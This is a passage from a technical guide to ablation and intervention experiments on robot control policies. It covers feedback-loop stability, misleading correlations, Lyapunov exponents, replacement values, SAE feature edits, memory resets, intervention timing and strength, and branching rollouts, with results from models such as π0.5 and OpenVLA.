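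| Environment | Gain | Share of the initial deviation after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = x + u | 0.5 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| x′ = x + u | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| x′ = 1.2x + u | 0.5 | 0.17 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| x′ = 1.2x + u | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 117 |

The long-run outcome depends on whether the multiplier on x is above or below 1. In the unstable environment, deviations shrink as long as the gain exceeds 0.2 and grow below that value, so the policy can lose more than half of its gain and still recover. Increasingly strong ablations may therefore have almost no effect on success until it suddenly collapses, without any sudden change in the component's contribution to each action.

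Late information can also destabilise a loop. If the policy in x′ = x + u acts on an observation three steps old, any gain above about 0.45 makes the arm swing in growing oscillations. A gain of 0.5 is then too strong, although it works well with fresh observations. An ablation that forces a policy to rely on older information could cause the same kind of failure without weakening the policy's response.

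### Why correlations in normal operation mislead

A cheaper approach would be to record many normal rollouts and look for variables that move together. Feedback undermines it. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integrating controller, whose output O changes at a rate proportional to the gap between a target R and a controlled variable P:

dO/dt = 100(R − P), with P = O + D

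Kennaway simulated the loop for 1,000 seconds with the target held at zero. The disturbance, D, varied randomly on a timescale of about a second, and the controller responded in about a hundredth of a second. The correlation between the output and the controlled variable, P, was 0.002, even though each directly causes the other. The correlation between the output and D was −0.999, even though D affects the output only through P, which was not significantly correlated with either.

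Both results follow from successful control. To keep P at zero, the output must cancel the disturbance, so their correlation is near −1. The other correlation is near zero because, with R at zero, the rate of change of O is proportional to P, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change over a long period. The integral of x·(dx/dt) is x²/2, so its value depends only on the start and end points. Its average therefore tends to zero as the period grows, and collecting more data does not reveal a correlation.

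Many methods for inferring causes from observations assume *faithfulness*, which roughly means that causally connected variables are correlated unless the structure of the causal graph rules it out. The usual defence of this assumption, that exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence, fails for control systems because they are designed to produce cancellation, and changing their parameters doesn't remove it. Gaps in measurement make causes even harder to infer. When Kennaway treated a tenth of the disturbance's variance as unmeasured, the correlation between the controlled variable P and the sum of output and measured disturbance fell to 0.13, although P exactly equals the output plus the full disturbance. The unmeasured part was small but still much larger than the variations that the controller left in P.

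The same problem affects *probes*, simple models that researchers train to predict some quantity from recorded activations. Suppose a robot carries bowls of different weights and has no weight sensor. Its motor commands must offset the weight to hold the bowl level, so a probe may predict the weight accurately from activations that only encode the command. A probe for the arm's deviation from its path may do badly, even if the deviation drives every correction, because the policy keeps the deviation close to zero and the recordings contain little variation to learn from.

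Interventions do not automatically solve the problem. In Kennaway's example, placing a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. Someone who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a candle sensor in the furnace. If an experimenter tries to set a variable that a controller is holding steady, the controller will cancel a weak intervention as it would any other disturbance, while a strong one forces the system into a state it would not normally enter. Kennaway adds that this resistance can help identify what a system controls.

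### Disturbing the loop to learn about it

Engineers face the same difficulty in *closed-loop system identification*, which means working out how a system responds to inputs while a controller is running. They often can't switch the controller off, because an unstable aircraft or chemical plant would fail without it.

Passive recordings are not enough to predict the effect of an ablation. Under the policy u = −0.5x, for example, the environments x′ = x + u and x′ = 1.2x + 1.4u both give x′ = 0.5x, so their states and actions are identical however many normal rollouts are recorded. But if an ablation removes the command u, a deviation stays constant in the first environment and grows by 20% a step in the second. Adding a small random number c to each command distinguishes the two, because it shifts the next state by c in the first and by 1.4c in the second.

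Injecting a known signal also removes a bias caused by noise. Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh (2026), in *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models*, write the input as u = f + c, where f is the controller's action and c is the injected signal. The action f depends on past outputs, which contain past noise, so the input is correlated with the noise and ordinary regression gives the wrong answer. The signal c is independent of the noise but still affects the input, which makes it an *instrumental variable*. For a single immediate effect, the estimate is

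effect = covariance(output, c) / covariance(input, c)

In Kennaway's loop, raising the output by one unit immediately raises P by one unit. Regressing P on O in the normal recordings gives a slope near zero, but the ratio above gives 1. The method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues extends this idea to effects spread over many time steps. They show that a controller can stabilise a system well and still leave the instrument weak, so the estimate needs more data. A slowly changing signal would be a weak instrument in Kennaway's loop, because the controller would cancel nearly all of it.

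For interpretability work, c can be a small push on the robot, a change to its command, or an ablation that the experimenter switches on and off at random. Adding c to the rollouts used to fit probes makes the deviations vary and breaks the tight link between the command and the disturbance it normally cancels.

Researchers who study a policy know the controller exactly, an advantage many engineers lack. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect methods of modeling a system inside a loop. Direct methods fit a model to the recorded inputs and outputs as if there were no loop, and can converge to the wrong model even with infinite data. Indirect methods first model how the whole loop responds to an injected signal, then use the known controller to recover the system inside it. They avoid this error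 in linear systems, and the paper extends them to nonlinear systems with an approximation.

### How small errors compound

A closely related question in imitation learning theory is how far apart the rollouts of an imitator and an expert can end up when the two behave slightly differently in the states the expert visits. Here, the ablated policy is like the imitator and the original policy is like the expert.

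Ross and Bagnell gave the classic bound on an imitator's compounding errors in 2010. Suppose the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an H-step task, measured in the expert's states. It makes Hε such errors on average, and each adds at most H to the loss, or 1 per step of the task. The total loss is therefore at most H²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss. The performance difference lemma gives the same bound if the imitator finishes each rollout after its error.

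The argument counts an action as either right or wrong, which suits a board game. But a robot command is a set of continuous numbers, which even an excellent imitator almost never reproduces exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner's average error shrinks as 1/n with n samples, while its probability of an inexact answer remains 1. This makes ε = 1, so the quadratic bound is useless. Most ablations have the same problem because they change nearly every command slightly.

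Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. For some families of tasks, the loss in execution is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 131 for 100. This happens even though the environment is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, meaning that disturbances die out exponentially fast. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert would destabilise the other's environment, and the learner can't determine from the demonstrations which environment it is in, so it can't both match the expert on the training data and guarantee stability in both environments.

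The theorem covers learners that see only demonstrations and produce smooth policies without memory, whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that some tasks behave this way, not that most do. In the simulations, errors compounded severely under ordinary imitation on one of these difficult tasks. A diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise, did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. However, if the environment may be unstable, no method that learns only from the kind of demonstrations in the theorem can rule out exponential growth in errors.

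The same paper also has a positive result, which is more useful for planning an ablation. If the *learned* policy and the environment together form a stable loop, the loss is at most a constant times the policy's error in states the expert visits, however long the task is. If deviations in a stable loop shrink by a factor ρ per step, a persistent change in the command shifts the state by at most C/(1 − ρ) times the size of the change, where C is a constant. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an offset of 0.2 gives a shift of 0.4, as in the first small loop. The loop must be stable while the ablated policy is running, so checking that it is stable under the original policy is not enough.

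### Measuring stability in trained policies

A *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. If two rollouts start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

δₜ ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

A negative exponent λ means that nearby trajectories converge, and a positive one means that they separate exponentially. In the small loops, λ is the natural logarithm of the multiplier, which is −0.69 for x′ = 0.5x and 0.095 for x′ = 1.1x. A system with many variables has one exponent per variable, and the largest usually dominates.

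In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured exponents for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated control tasks. They shifted the state by 10⁻⁴ in each dimension, followed the effects for 1,000 steps and averaged over 20 starting states. Every ten steps they rescaled the separations and reset their directions, because a separation would otherwise soon become too large to keep growing at its initial rate. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. On the walking and running tasks, all three had positive exponents. With no policy acting, the exponents were zero, so the separation came from the feedback loop and not from the simulated bodies alone.

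These policies still earned high rewards. Their trajectories separated but stayed within a limited region, a combination known as *chaos*. In one SAC walking policy, changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees made the movements clearly different after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. Ablating almost any component of such a policy would change its later movements. That change is evidence about the component only if it is larger than the change an irrelevant disturbance about as large as the ablation would cause.

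Later measurements show that two policies can do the same task equally well with very different stability. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) fine-tunes existing policies to stay close to a successful trajectory. For SAC policies that make a simulated humanoid walk, this reduced the exponent from 0.19 to 0.003, while the average return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. A small deviation doubles in under four steps with the original exponent and in about 200 with the new one. The paper attributes the instability to the original reward, which depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy gains nothing by correcting deviations elsewhere in the body. However, a policy with a low exponent can still perform badly. Policies trained with another algorithm, PPO, had an exponent of 0.012 on the same task and a return of only 28.

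Measurements of recurrent policies need to include memory. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, combined the environment's state and the network's memory into one joint state and compared pairs of rollouts over 1,000 steps. Their agents solved mazes and platform games repeatedly, with the memory carried over from one episode to the next. The distance between paired rollouts shrank on average in trained networks and grew in randomly initialised ones. Trained agents soon returned to their usual repeating cycle after a disturbance to either the environment or the memory. Pulse effects should therefore fade quickly in such agents, although the result may not extend to tasks without this repetition.

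### How training in the loop shapes stability

In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) explain how a trained policy comes to have a stable loop. Their recurrent network of 100 neurons applies a force to a mass to bring it to rest at a target. The network observes the mass's position but not its velocity.

The analysis combines the network and the environment into one set of linear equations, whose *eigenvalues* act like the multiplier in the small loops. If all of them have magnitude below 1, deviations die out, and if any has magnitude above 1, some deviation grows. The network's own eigenvalues do not fully explain how learning proceeds.

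When the network learns by controlling the mass, training has three stages:

- The network first learns to push against the current position. This reduces the loss quickly, but the joint system is unstable, and the mass swings past the target a little further each time.
- Progress then stalls until the network has learned to infer velocity from past positions. The stall ends when the eigenvalues of the joint system fall below 1 in magnitude.
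- Finally, the network refines its control, and the mass moves quickly to the target without oscillating.

The stall occurs because changes that improve control over the next few steps tend to push the eigenvalues outwards, while long-term stability requires them to move inwards. Ger and Barak confirmed this by varying the length of the training episodes, and found that shorter episodes pushed the eigenvalues towards instability. They also trained an identical network open loop, to copy the outputs of a finished controller on random inputs. Its error on those inputs fell steadily, but its performance when controlling the mass became much worse for a time before it recovered.

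This suggests that ablating a velocity signal in the finished network would leave the policy with something like its first-stage strategy, which responds sensibly at each moment but is unstable over time. The oscillations can grow slowly. For a push of 0.01 times the position, they grow by about 28% in 50 steps and twelvefold in 500. An experimenter who tested only 50 steps could easily conclude that the velocity signal hardly matters.

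### Setting the observation horizon

A few paired rollouts show how long an experiment needs to run:

1. Save several states from each phase of the task, including the policy's memory and any queued commands. From each state, run the policy twice with the same random numbers, once unchanged and once after a slight shift of the state.
2. Record the distance δ between the two rollouts at every step, with each variable scaled to its normal range. Estimate the rate as λ = (1/K) ln(δ_K/δ₀), using a number of steps K over which the distance is still growing or shrinking steadily. If the policy outputs chunks, K should span several of them.
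3. Repeat with shifts in other directions and of twice the size. If doubling the shift doubles the later distance, linear predictions are reasonable at this scale.
4. Repeat with the ablation active in both rollouts, because it may have changed the stability of the loop.

If the rate is negative, about 95% of a small deviation is gone after 3/|λ| steps, which is roughly four steps for x′ = 0.5x and ten for x′ = 0.75x. The experimenter has to measure the effect of a pulse within this window. For a sustained intervention, the experimenter should wait at least this long for the state to settle at its new value. If the rate is close to zero, deviations persist, and the whole rollout matters.

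A positive rate λ limits how long individual trajectories remain comparable. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state are no longer meaningful. A deviation grows by a factor of only about 2.7 in that time, however, so a very small one remains traceable for several Lyapunov times. Growing from δ₀ to d takes ln(d/δ₀)/λ steps. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, where λ is 0.16, the Lyapunov time is about six steps, but a deviation of 10⁻⁴ needs about 57 steps to reach 1. After that, the experimenter should compare averages over many rollouts, such as the success rate, instead of following single pairs.

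If the ablated loop has a small positive growth rate, running it past the usual end of the task may reveal a failure that the benchmark's time limit hides.

### Where linear prediction fails

All these estimates assume that a slightly larger deviation has a slightly larger effect. This fails at contact. A gripper that is 2 mm off may clear the rim of a bowl, while one that is 3 mm off hits it. A rate measured in open space doesn't capture this sudden change, and a rate averaged over the whole task can hide it. The experimenter needs separate measurements just before contact, with shifts as large as those the ablation causes.

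Discrete actions produce thresholds too. In a game, an edit can change the network's preference for each move without changing the move it chooses. The game takes a different course only when another move becomes the most preferred. In Sokoban, the smallest possible change to the board moves the player or a box by a whole square, so a rate can't be measured by shifting the board slightly. Li and colleagues could still measure a rate in mazes with four possible moves because their joint state includes the network's continuous memory. For the board itself, it is more informative to count how often the next move changes and record what follows when it does.

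Motors also have limits. In the first small loop, the policy needed a command of −0.2 to cancel the offset. If the motor can't take commands below −0.1, the arm drifts 0.1 further away at every step. A policy may therefore correct steering completely at a low strength but fail to correct it at a slightly higher one.

Irreversible events can make an unstable situation look stable. Once a bowl has fallen off the table, it stays on the floor, and the distance between two rollouts in which it has fallen may shrink with time. The estimated rate is then negative, even though both rollouts have failed. Before estimating any rate, the experimenter should mark the step at which such an event occurs and analyse the event's probability separately.

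## Setting the value, timing, duration and strength of an intervention

To ablate a component, an experimenter must choose what to write in its place, what to do with the policy's memory, when to start and stop, and how strong to make the edit. These choices can determine the result. On one robot task described below, suppressing a feature of π0.5 only in short windows left the success rate at 100%, while suppressing the same feature for the whole rollout reduced it to zero.

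### The replacement value

A network has no setting that marks a component as absent, so an ablation must replace the component's value with another one. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its value on another input drawn from that set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs, unless the feature stays active throughout the task.

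The choice of replacement value can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that its method had identified as producing a language model's prediction and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros looked better partly because they also removed components that opposed the prediction.

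Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. *Deletion* removes information about the current input. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's value with the constant that disturbs the model's outputs least. They tested this *optimal ablation* on a small language model that had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of the four replacement values carries information about the current input, so most of the damage from the three standard methods came from spoofing.

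In a feedback loop, spoofing can get worse as the rollout continues. Suppose a component encodes the distance from the gripper to the bowl, which averages 10 cm in normal rollouts. Setting the component to this average does little harm while the gripper is about 10 cm away. But the arm keeps moving, and when the fingers touch the bowl, the component still encodes 10 cm while the camera image shows contact, a combination that never occurred in normal rollouts.

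A small loop shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an arm's position x updates as x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5r, where r is the network's internal reading of x. In the reference rollouts, r has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows where the arm ends up if it starts at zero and an ablation replaces r for 20 steps.

| Value written | Average position after 20 steps | Standard deviation between rollouts |
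|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | −1.0 | 0 |
| One random draw, held for the whole rollout | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| A new random draw at every step | −1.0 | 0.45 |

All four remove the same information. Zero is harmless here only because a zero command leaves the arm where it is. If the component encoded the gripper's height, zero might mean the surface of the table. Anyone who resamples should also say how often they draw a new value, because a single draw held throughout pushes the arm steadily in one direction, while repeated draws partly cancel out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws each random replacement once and uses it in both of the conditions it compares, so that the conditions don't differ by chance. Doing the same for rollouts means saving the whole sequence of draws and reusing it.

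The choice of reference set also matters, because mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across it (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). A mean over moments of grasping removes the bowl's exact position but keeps the fact that the robot is grasping, while a mean over whole rollouts removes both. Reference values from the same phase of the task cause less spoofing. The experimenter should identify the phase from the ablated rollout, because an ablated arm may still be approaching the bowl at a step when a normal one is already carrying it.

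### Checking whether the value still fits

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that edited activations often leave the network's normal range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks whether activations have left this range using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an activation is from the mean relative to the normal spread in each direction. By default, the library flags distances above 2.

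That threshold needs adjusting for activations with many dimensions. In d dimensions, even a normal activation is typically about √d from the mean, which is 32 for the 1,024 dimensions of π0.5's action expert. It is safer to set the threshold using normal activations that were not used to fit the mean and spread. The check also can't detect a bad mean ablation at the ablated component, because the mean is always at distance zero. Measuring at a later layer, where the replacement has combined with other signals, is more informative.

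If this distance grows during the rollout, either the replacement no longer fits or the scene has become unfamiliar. Running the intact network on the same observations helps tell which. If its activations are also unusual, the scene is at least part of the cause.

Replacement values can also come from a recording. Grant and colleagues recorded activations during one task and wrote them into a rollout of another, step by step. In under 5% of episodes, the recording ran out before the rollout ended, and the policy continued unmodified. In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions in the chunk, and the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of episodes. These are the last two of 18 layers (numbered from zero), so the current image had little remaining influence on the commands. An edit this complete comes close to replaying recorded commands, with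 the feedback loop effectively open. Replaying the recorded commands would be a useful control.

### Editing a feature without replacing the rest

An SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature values z = Enc(h), from which its decoder produces an approximation, Dec(z). Writing an edited approximation back into the network would also discard everything the SAE failed to capture. In OpenVLA, writing back even an unedited approximation made the policy fail almost completely at three of four tested layers. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore use a *residual-preserving edit* in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*:

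h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here z′ is the same list with the chosen feature multiplied by α. Whatever the SAE missed stays in h. Because the decoder is linear, the edit to feature i simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the activation. Setting α = 0 removes the feature's contribution, values between 0 and 1 weaken it, and values above 1 strengthen it. With α = 1 the activation is unchanged. Grant and colleagues found independent evidence that the residual matters. When they averaged activations over the action positions before encoding them, writing back the approximation left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 7%, compared with 80% when they encoded each position separately. The collapse disappeared when they kept the residual.

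When an intervention scales a feature, the size of the edit depends on the feature's current activation, so it changes during a rollout and vanishes whenever the feature is inactive. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active. In control terms, scaling a feature that responds to the arm's position changes the loop gain and can make the loop unstable, while adding a constant amount acts as an offset. The two interventions can therefore have different effects late in a rollout, even if they change the first command equally.

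Setting α to zero may not remove all the information, because the residual or other features may carry some of it. Re-encoding h′ shows whether the feature is still active, and a probe can test whether the information remains.

### What to do with memory

In a recurrent policy, the experimenter can keep the memory the ablated network produces, restore the memory the intact network would have stored, or edit only the memory. The choice has to be explicit because a single edit to memory can affect the rest of the rollout.

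In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) added a recurrent memory to π0.5 and trained the policy on three simulated tasks that can't be solved from the current image alone. The robot had to hold down a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, cross a passage 6 to 9 seconds after a brief cue, or intercept a moving target that had disappeared from view. They then cleared the memory without changing the weights, either once or every time the policy generated actions.

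| Task | Normal success rate | Cleared once | Cleared every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the button | 94.0% | 2.0% (at 3.0 s) | 0% |
| Cross the passage | 90.0% | 26.0% (at 6.0 s) | 0% |
| Intercept the target | 47.3% | 5.0% (at 0.6 s) | 0% |

Resetting the memory once caused most of the drop in performance, because later observations rarely replace the erased information. In the interception task, for example, the target disappears at 0.55 seconds, and the reset at 0.6 seconds erases what the policy had stored about the target's speed.

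Clearing a policy's memory could also cause spoofing, since an empty memory normally means that an episode has just begun. To isolate the effect of deletion, Liang and colleagues trained another robot policy, Diffusion Policy, with its memory reset at every observation from the start of training. It succeeded in only 0.3% of button trials and 6.2% of passage trials, compared with 81.2% and 97.3% for the version with working memory. An empty memory cannot mislead a policy that never had a usable one, so missing information is enough to explain nearly all of the loss under repeated clearing. The comparison does not show how much of the damage from a single reset comes from spoofing.

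To restore memory during a long ablation, the experimenter can run the intact network alongside the ablated one on the observations from the ablated rollout, and copy the intact network's memory into the ablated one at every step. Memory copied from a normal rollout may be wrong, because the bowl or gripper may be somewhere else in the ablated rollout.

### Edits to action chunks

A policy that outputs actions in chunks can respond to an edit only when it generates a new chunk. On the real robot that Jin and colleagues used, π0.5 generated a chunk every 50 control steps, or 1.7 seconds, so it generated only six in a 300-step rollout. A 10-step window placed at random in that rollout would include the generation of a chunk only a fifth of the time. An edit to the network during any other window would have no effect, and an edit that did take effect would affect 50 steps of movement.

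π0.5's action expert also runs several times to refine each chunk, with separate activations for each future command. Jin and colleagues match the activation at offset j in a chunk generated at step t to environment step t + j. An experimenter could use this to edit only the commands for chosen steps, although attention between positions may spread the edit to neighbouring commands. In the memory policy of Liang and colleagues, the memory updates once per decision and then stays fixed during refinement, so one edit to it influences the whole chunk.

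Researchers should therefore report the number of edited decisions as well as the number of steps, and whether the robot discarded the edited commands still in the queue when the window ended. If it kept them, the intervention lasted longer than the window.

### Suppressing one feature for different lengths of time

Jin and colleagues tested the timing and duration of interventions at layer 17 of π0.5's action expert. They chose three tasks from each of four LIBERO suites and, for each task, one feature whose activity changed around recurring events in the robot's movement. Each task had 15 starting states from which the unmodified policy had succeeded. They set the feature to zero with the residual-preserving edit, either for the whole rollout or in one of three windows. Two windows covered the last 10 steps and the last 30 steps before the point at which the unmodified rollout had finished.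 The third was the 30-step period before the last 30 steps in which the feature was most active. As a control, they suppressed a random feature over the last 30 steps, using the same feature for all three tasks in a suite.

The table gives the number of successes out of 15, with the tasks numbered as in LIBERO. "Long" is LIBERO-Long.

| Task | Last 10 steps | Last 30 steps | Earlier 30 steps | Whole rollout | Random feature, last 30 |
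|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Spatial 5 | 13 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Spatial 7 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Object 1 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| Object 5 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Object 7 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 15 |
| Goal 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Goal 5 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Goal 7 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Long 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Long 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
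| Long 7 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| **Mean success rate** | **83.9%** | **71.1%** | **58.3%** | **16.7%** | **91.7%** |

The two final windows give the clearest evidence about duration because one contains the other. Extending suppression from 10 to 30 steps lowered success in seven tasks and raised it in none. Suppression over the whole rollout reduced mean success further, to 16.7%, but this mean does not represent any individual task, because ten tasks always failed and two always succeeded.

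On Long 7, suppressing the feature in any one of the three windows did no harm, but suppressing it for the whole rollout always caused failure. Either the feature matters at a time outside the windows, or the policy can tolerate a short disturbance but not a continuous one. Suppressing the feature everywhere except in the tested windows would help distinguish these explanations. Across all 12 tasks, if suppression in the last and the earlier 30-step windows reduced success independently, suppressing the feature in both would leave an average success rate of about 47%. The success rate under whole-rollout suppression is far lower, which fits either explanation.

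The results are weaker evidence about when the feature matters. Editing during the earlier window led to lower success than editing during the last 30 steps on six tasks, higher success on two and equal success on four. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two 29% of the time. The earlier window also received a stronger edit in many rollouts, because the experimenters chose it for high activation and the size of the edit is proportional to activation. A fair comparison of timing would use the same total edit size in both windows.

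Another problem is that the final windows are timed from a reference rollout. If suppression delays the robot, the window ends before the task is finished, and the intact policy can then complete it. In one LIBERO-Spatial example from the paper, the unmodified policy finished after 97 steps and the limit was 220, so a policy disturbed just before step 97 could have more than 100 steps to recover. The 83.9% success rate therefore doesn't show that the feature is unimportant at the end of a task. Completion times would show whether suppression had only delayed the robot.

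Choosing starting states where the unmodified policy had succeeded makes the baseline success rate 100%. π0.5 generates actions from random noise, so a second unmodified run could fail from some of those states unless the experimenter reuses the same noise. This is probably a small problem here, since the policy succeeds in about 96% of ordinary rollouts, but repeating the unmodified run would measure it. The selection also hides any benefit from suppression, because the success rate cannot rise above 100%.

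The random control supports the claim that the chosen features matter more than an arbitrary feature in the last 30 steps, but it provides no comparison for the earlier window or the whole rollout. It also shows that Long 5 is a fragile task, since the random feature left only 4 successes and the chosen one 2. With 15 trials, a difference of this size is weak evidence. A result of 13 successes out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 96%.

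### Choosing when to start and stop

Interventions that start at a fixed time often miss the moment when they would help. Zhou and colleagues steered π0.5 on eight simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 trials per task and condition. Success was 23.6% without steering and 22.4% with steering available throughout. Waiting 10 or 20 decisions before steering gave 24.6% and 24.9%, gains that are within sampling error. Success reached 36.1% when steering switched on only if two conditions held: the feature's activity so far in the rollout could be compared reliably with earlier rollouts, and it was closer to the failed ones than to the successful ones. Requiring only the second condition gave 23.1%.

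In causal tests, an intervention window should usually start at an event in the current rollout, such as the first contact between finger and bowl, rather than at a step taken from a reference rollout. The window should then last for a set number of decisions. If it ended when the robot lifted the bowl, an edit that delayed the lift would also prolong itself. Rollouts in which the starting event never happens should stay in the comparison, for both the edited and unedited conditions.

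### Strength

An intervention can weaken a feature without setting it to zero. On LIBERO-Long, Jin and colleagues varied the scaling factor α from 0, which sets the feature to zero, to 1, which leaves it unchanged, at four layers of the action expert. At every layer, success rose from collapse to the normal rate, mostly within a narrow range of α. For a given activation, the size of the edit changes smoothly with α, so the sudden rise in success must come from the network, the feedback loop or the yes-or-no success test. The unstable loop in the previous section had a similar threshold.

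The range of α over which success changes differs between features. For one layer-5 feature on a bowl task, the policy succeeded in 0 of 30 trials at α = 0 and 29 of 30 at α = 0.5. But at layer 11, with different features and tasks, α = 0.7 lowered average success from 94.7% to 70.7%. No value of α counts as mild for every feature. The size of h′ − h and the resulting change in the command at a fixed state are easier to compare between features than α.

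Testing only two strengths can easily give the false impression that strength doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues found that success averaged 75.8% and 75.7% with steering coefficients of 1 and 2, compared with 69.0% without steering. Halving the injection strength likewise didn't change the result Grant and colleagues reported. In both cases, the important change may happen at a weaker setting.

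A control edit should be the same size as the edit being tested. Jin and colleagues used such a control at layer 17 of the action expert, on 20 tasks with ten starting states each. Scaling the selected feature by 0.6 lowered success from 99% to 77%, while an edit of the same size along a randomly constructed direction lowered it to 89%. Almost half of the drop could therefore come from the size of the disturbance alone. The same comparison in OpenVLA found no clear effect for any direction, so it could not show whether editing the selected feature matters more than a random edit of the same size.

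### Testing windows and strengths together

Testing a grid of windows and strengths avoids basing a conclusion on one arbitrary setting. For the bowl task, the windows could be the approach, the grasp, the carry, the placement and the whole rollout, with α set to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Running each of the 20 combinations from 20 starting states, then repeating every run with an equal-sized edit in a random direction, takes 800 rollouts. Another 20 rollouts with α = 1, which leaves the activation unchanged, check the editing code and provide the repeated baseline. The experimenter can then add strengths where success changes fastest and rollouts where the comparison is close.

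| Pattern in the grid | Likely meaning | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls in one window, even with a weak edit | The feature matters in that phase | Move the window slightly earlier and later |
| Success falls only near α = 0 | Part of the feature's normal activity is enough | Test more strengths near zero |
| Short windows are harmless but the whole rollout fails | Damage accumulates, or the windows missed a critical moment | Suppress everywhere except in the tested windows |
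| Longer windows cause failure at weaker strengths | Errors build up over time | Compare short, strong edits with long, weak ones of equal total size |
| The random direction does equal damage | The policy is sensitive to any edit of that size | Use weaker edits |
| A partial edit does more harm than a full one | The intermediate value may be misleading | Try a different replacement value |
| Nothing changes, even at α = 0 for the whole rollout | The task does not need the feature, or something compensates | Check the fixed-state effect and the arm's path |

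The right window length depends partly on the loop's stability. In a stable loop, extending a window beyond the settling time adds little further displacement, but in an unstable loop, a weak edit that looks harmless for 30 steps can still make the policy fail after 100.

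## Comparing rollouts that start from the same state

A rollout can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to an edit, such as an easy arrangement of objects or a lucky draw of the policy's random noise. *Branching* removes much of this variation. The experimenter stops a rollout at some step, saves everything that determines its future, and continues it twice, once with the edit and once without. If both continuations share the same random events, any difference between them is due to the edit.

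### Saving a state and branching from it

1. Choose branch points by a rule that ignores how the rollout ended, such as the first moment the gripper comes within 6 cm of the bowl.
2. Save the position and velocity of every joint and object, the pose the arm's controller is aiming for, the policy's memory, its stored observations and queued actions, the random seeds of policy and simulator, and the number of steps left.
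3. Restore the saved state and continue without an edit. The result should match the original rollout exactly.
4. Restore it again and continue with the edit. Record the distance between the two continuations at every step, the first step at which their actions differ, and the first event, such as a contact or a drop, that happens in only one of them.
5. Repeat from many branch points, taken from many different rollouts.

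Step 3 often fails at first because simulators contain state that is easy to miss. CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out five instructions in a row. When *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) restored saved CALVIN states, the scene drifted by up to 1 cm, which is enough to turn a clean grasp into a collision. The paper solved this by starting a fresh simulator process for every continuation and replaying the recorded actions from the initial reset up to the branch point. This takes longer but also rebuilds the hidden state.

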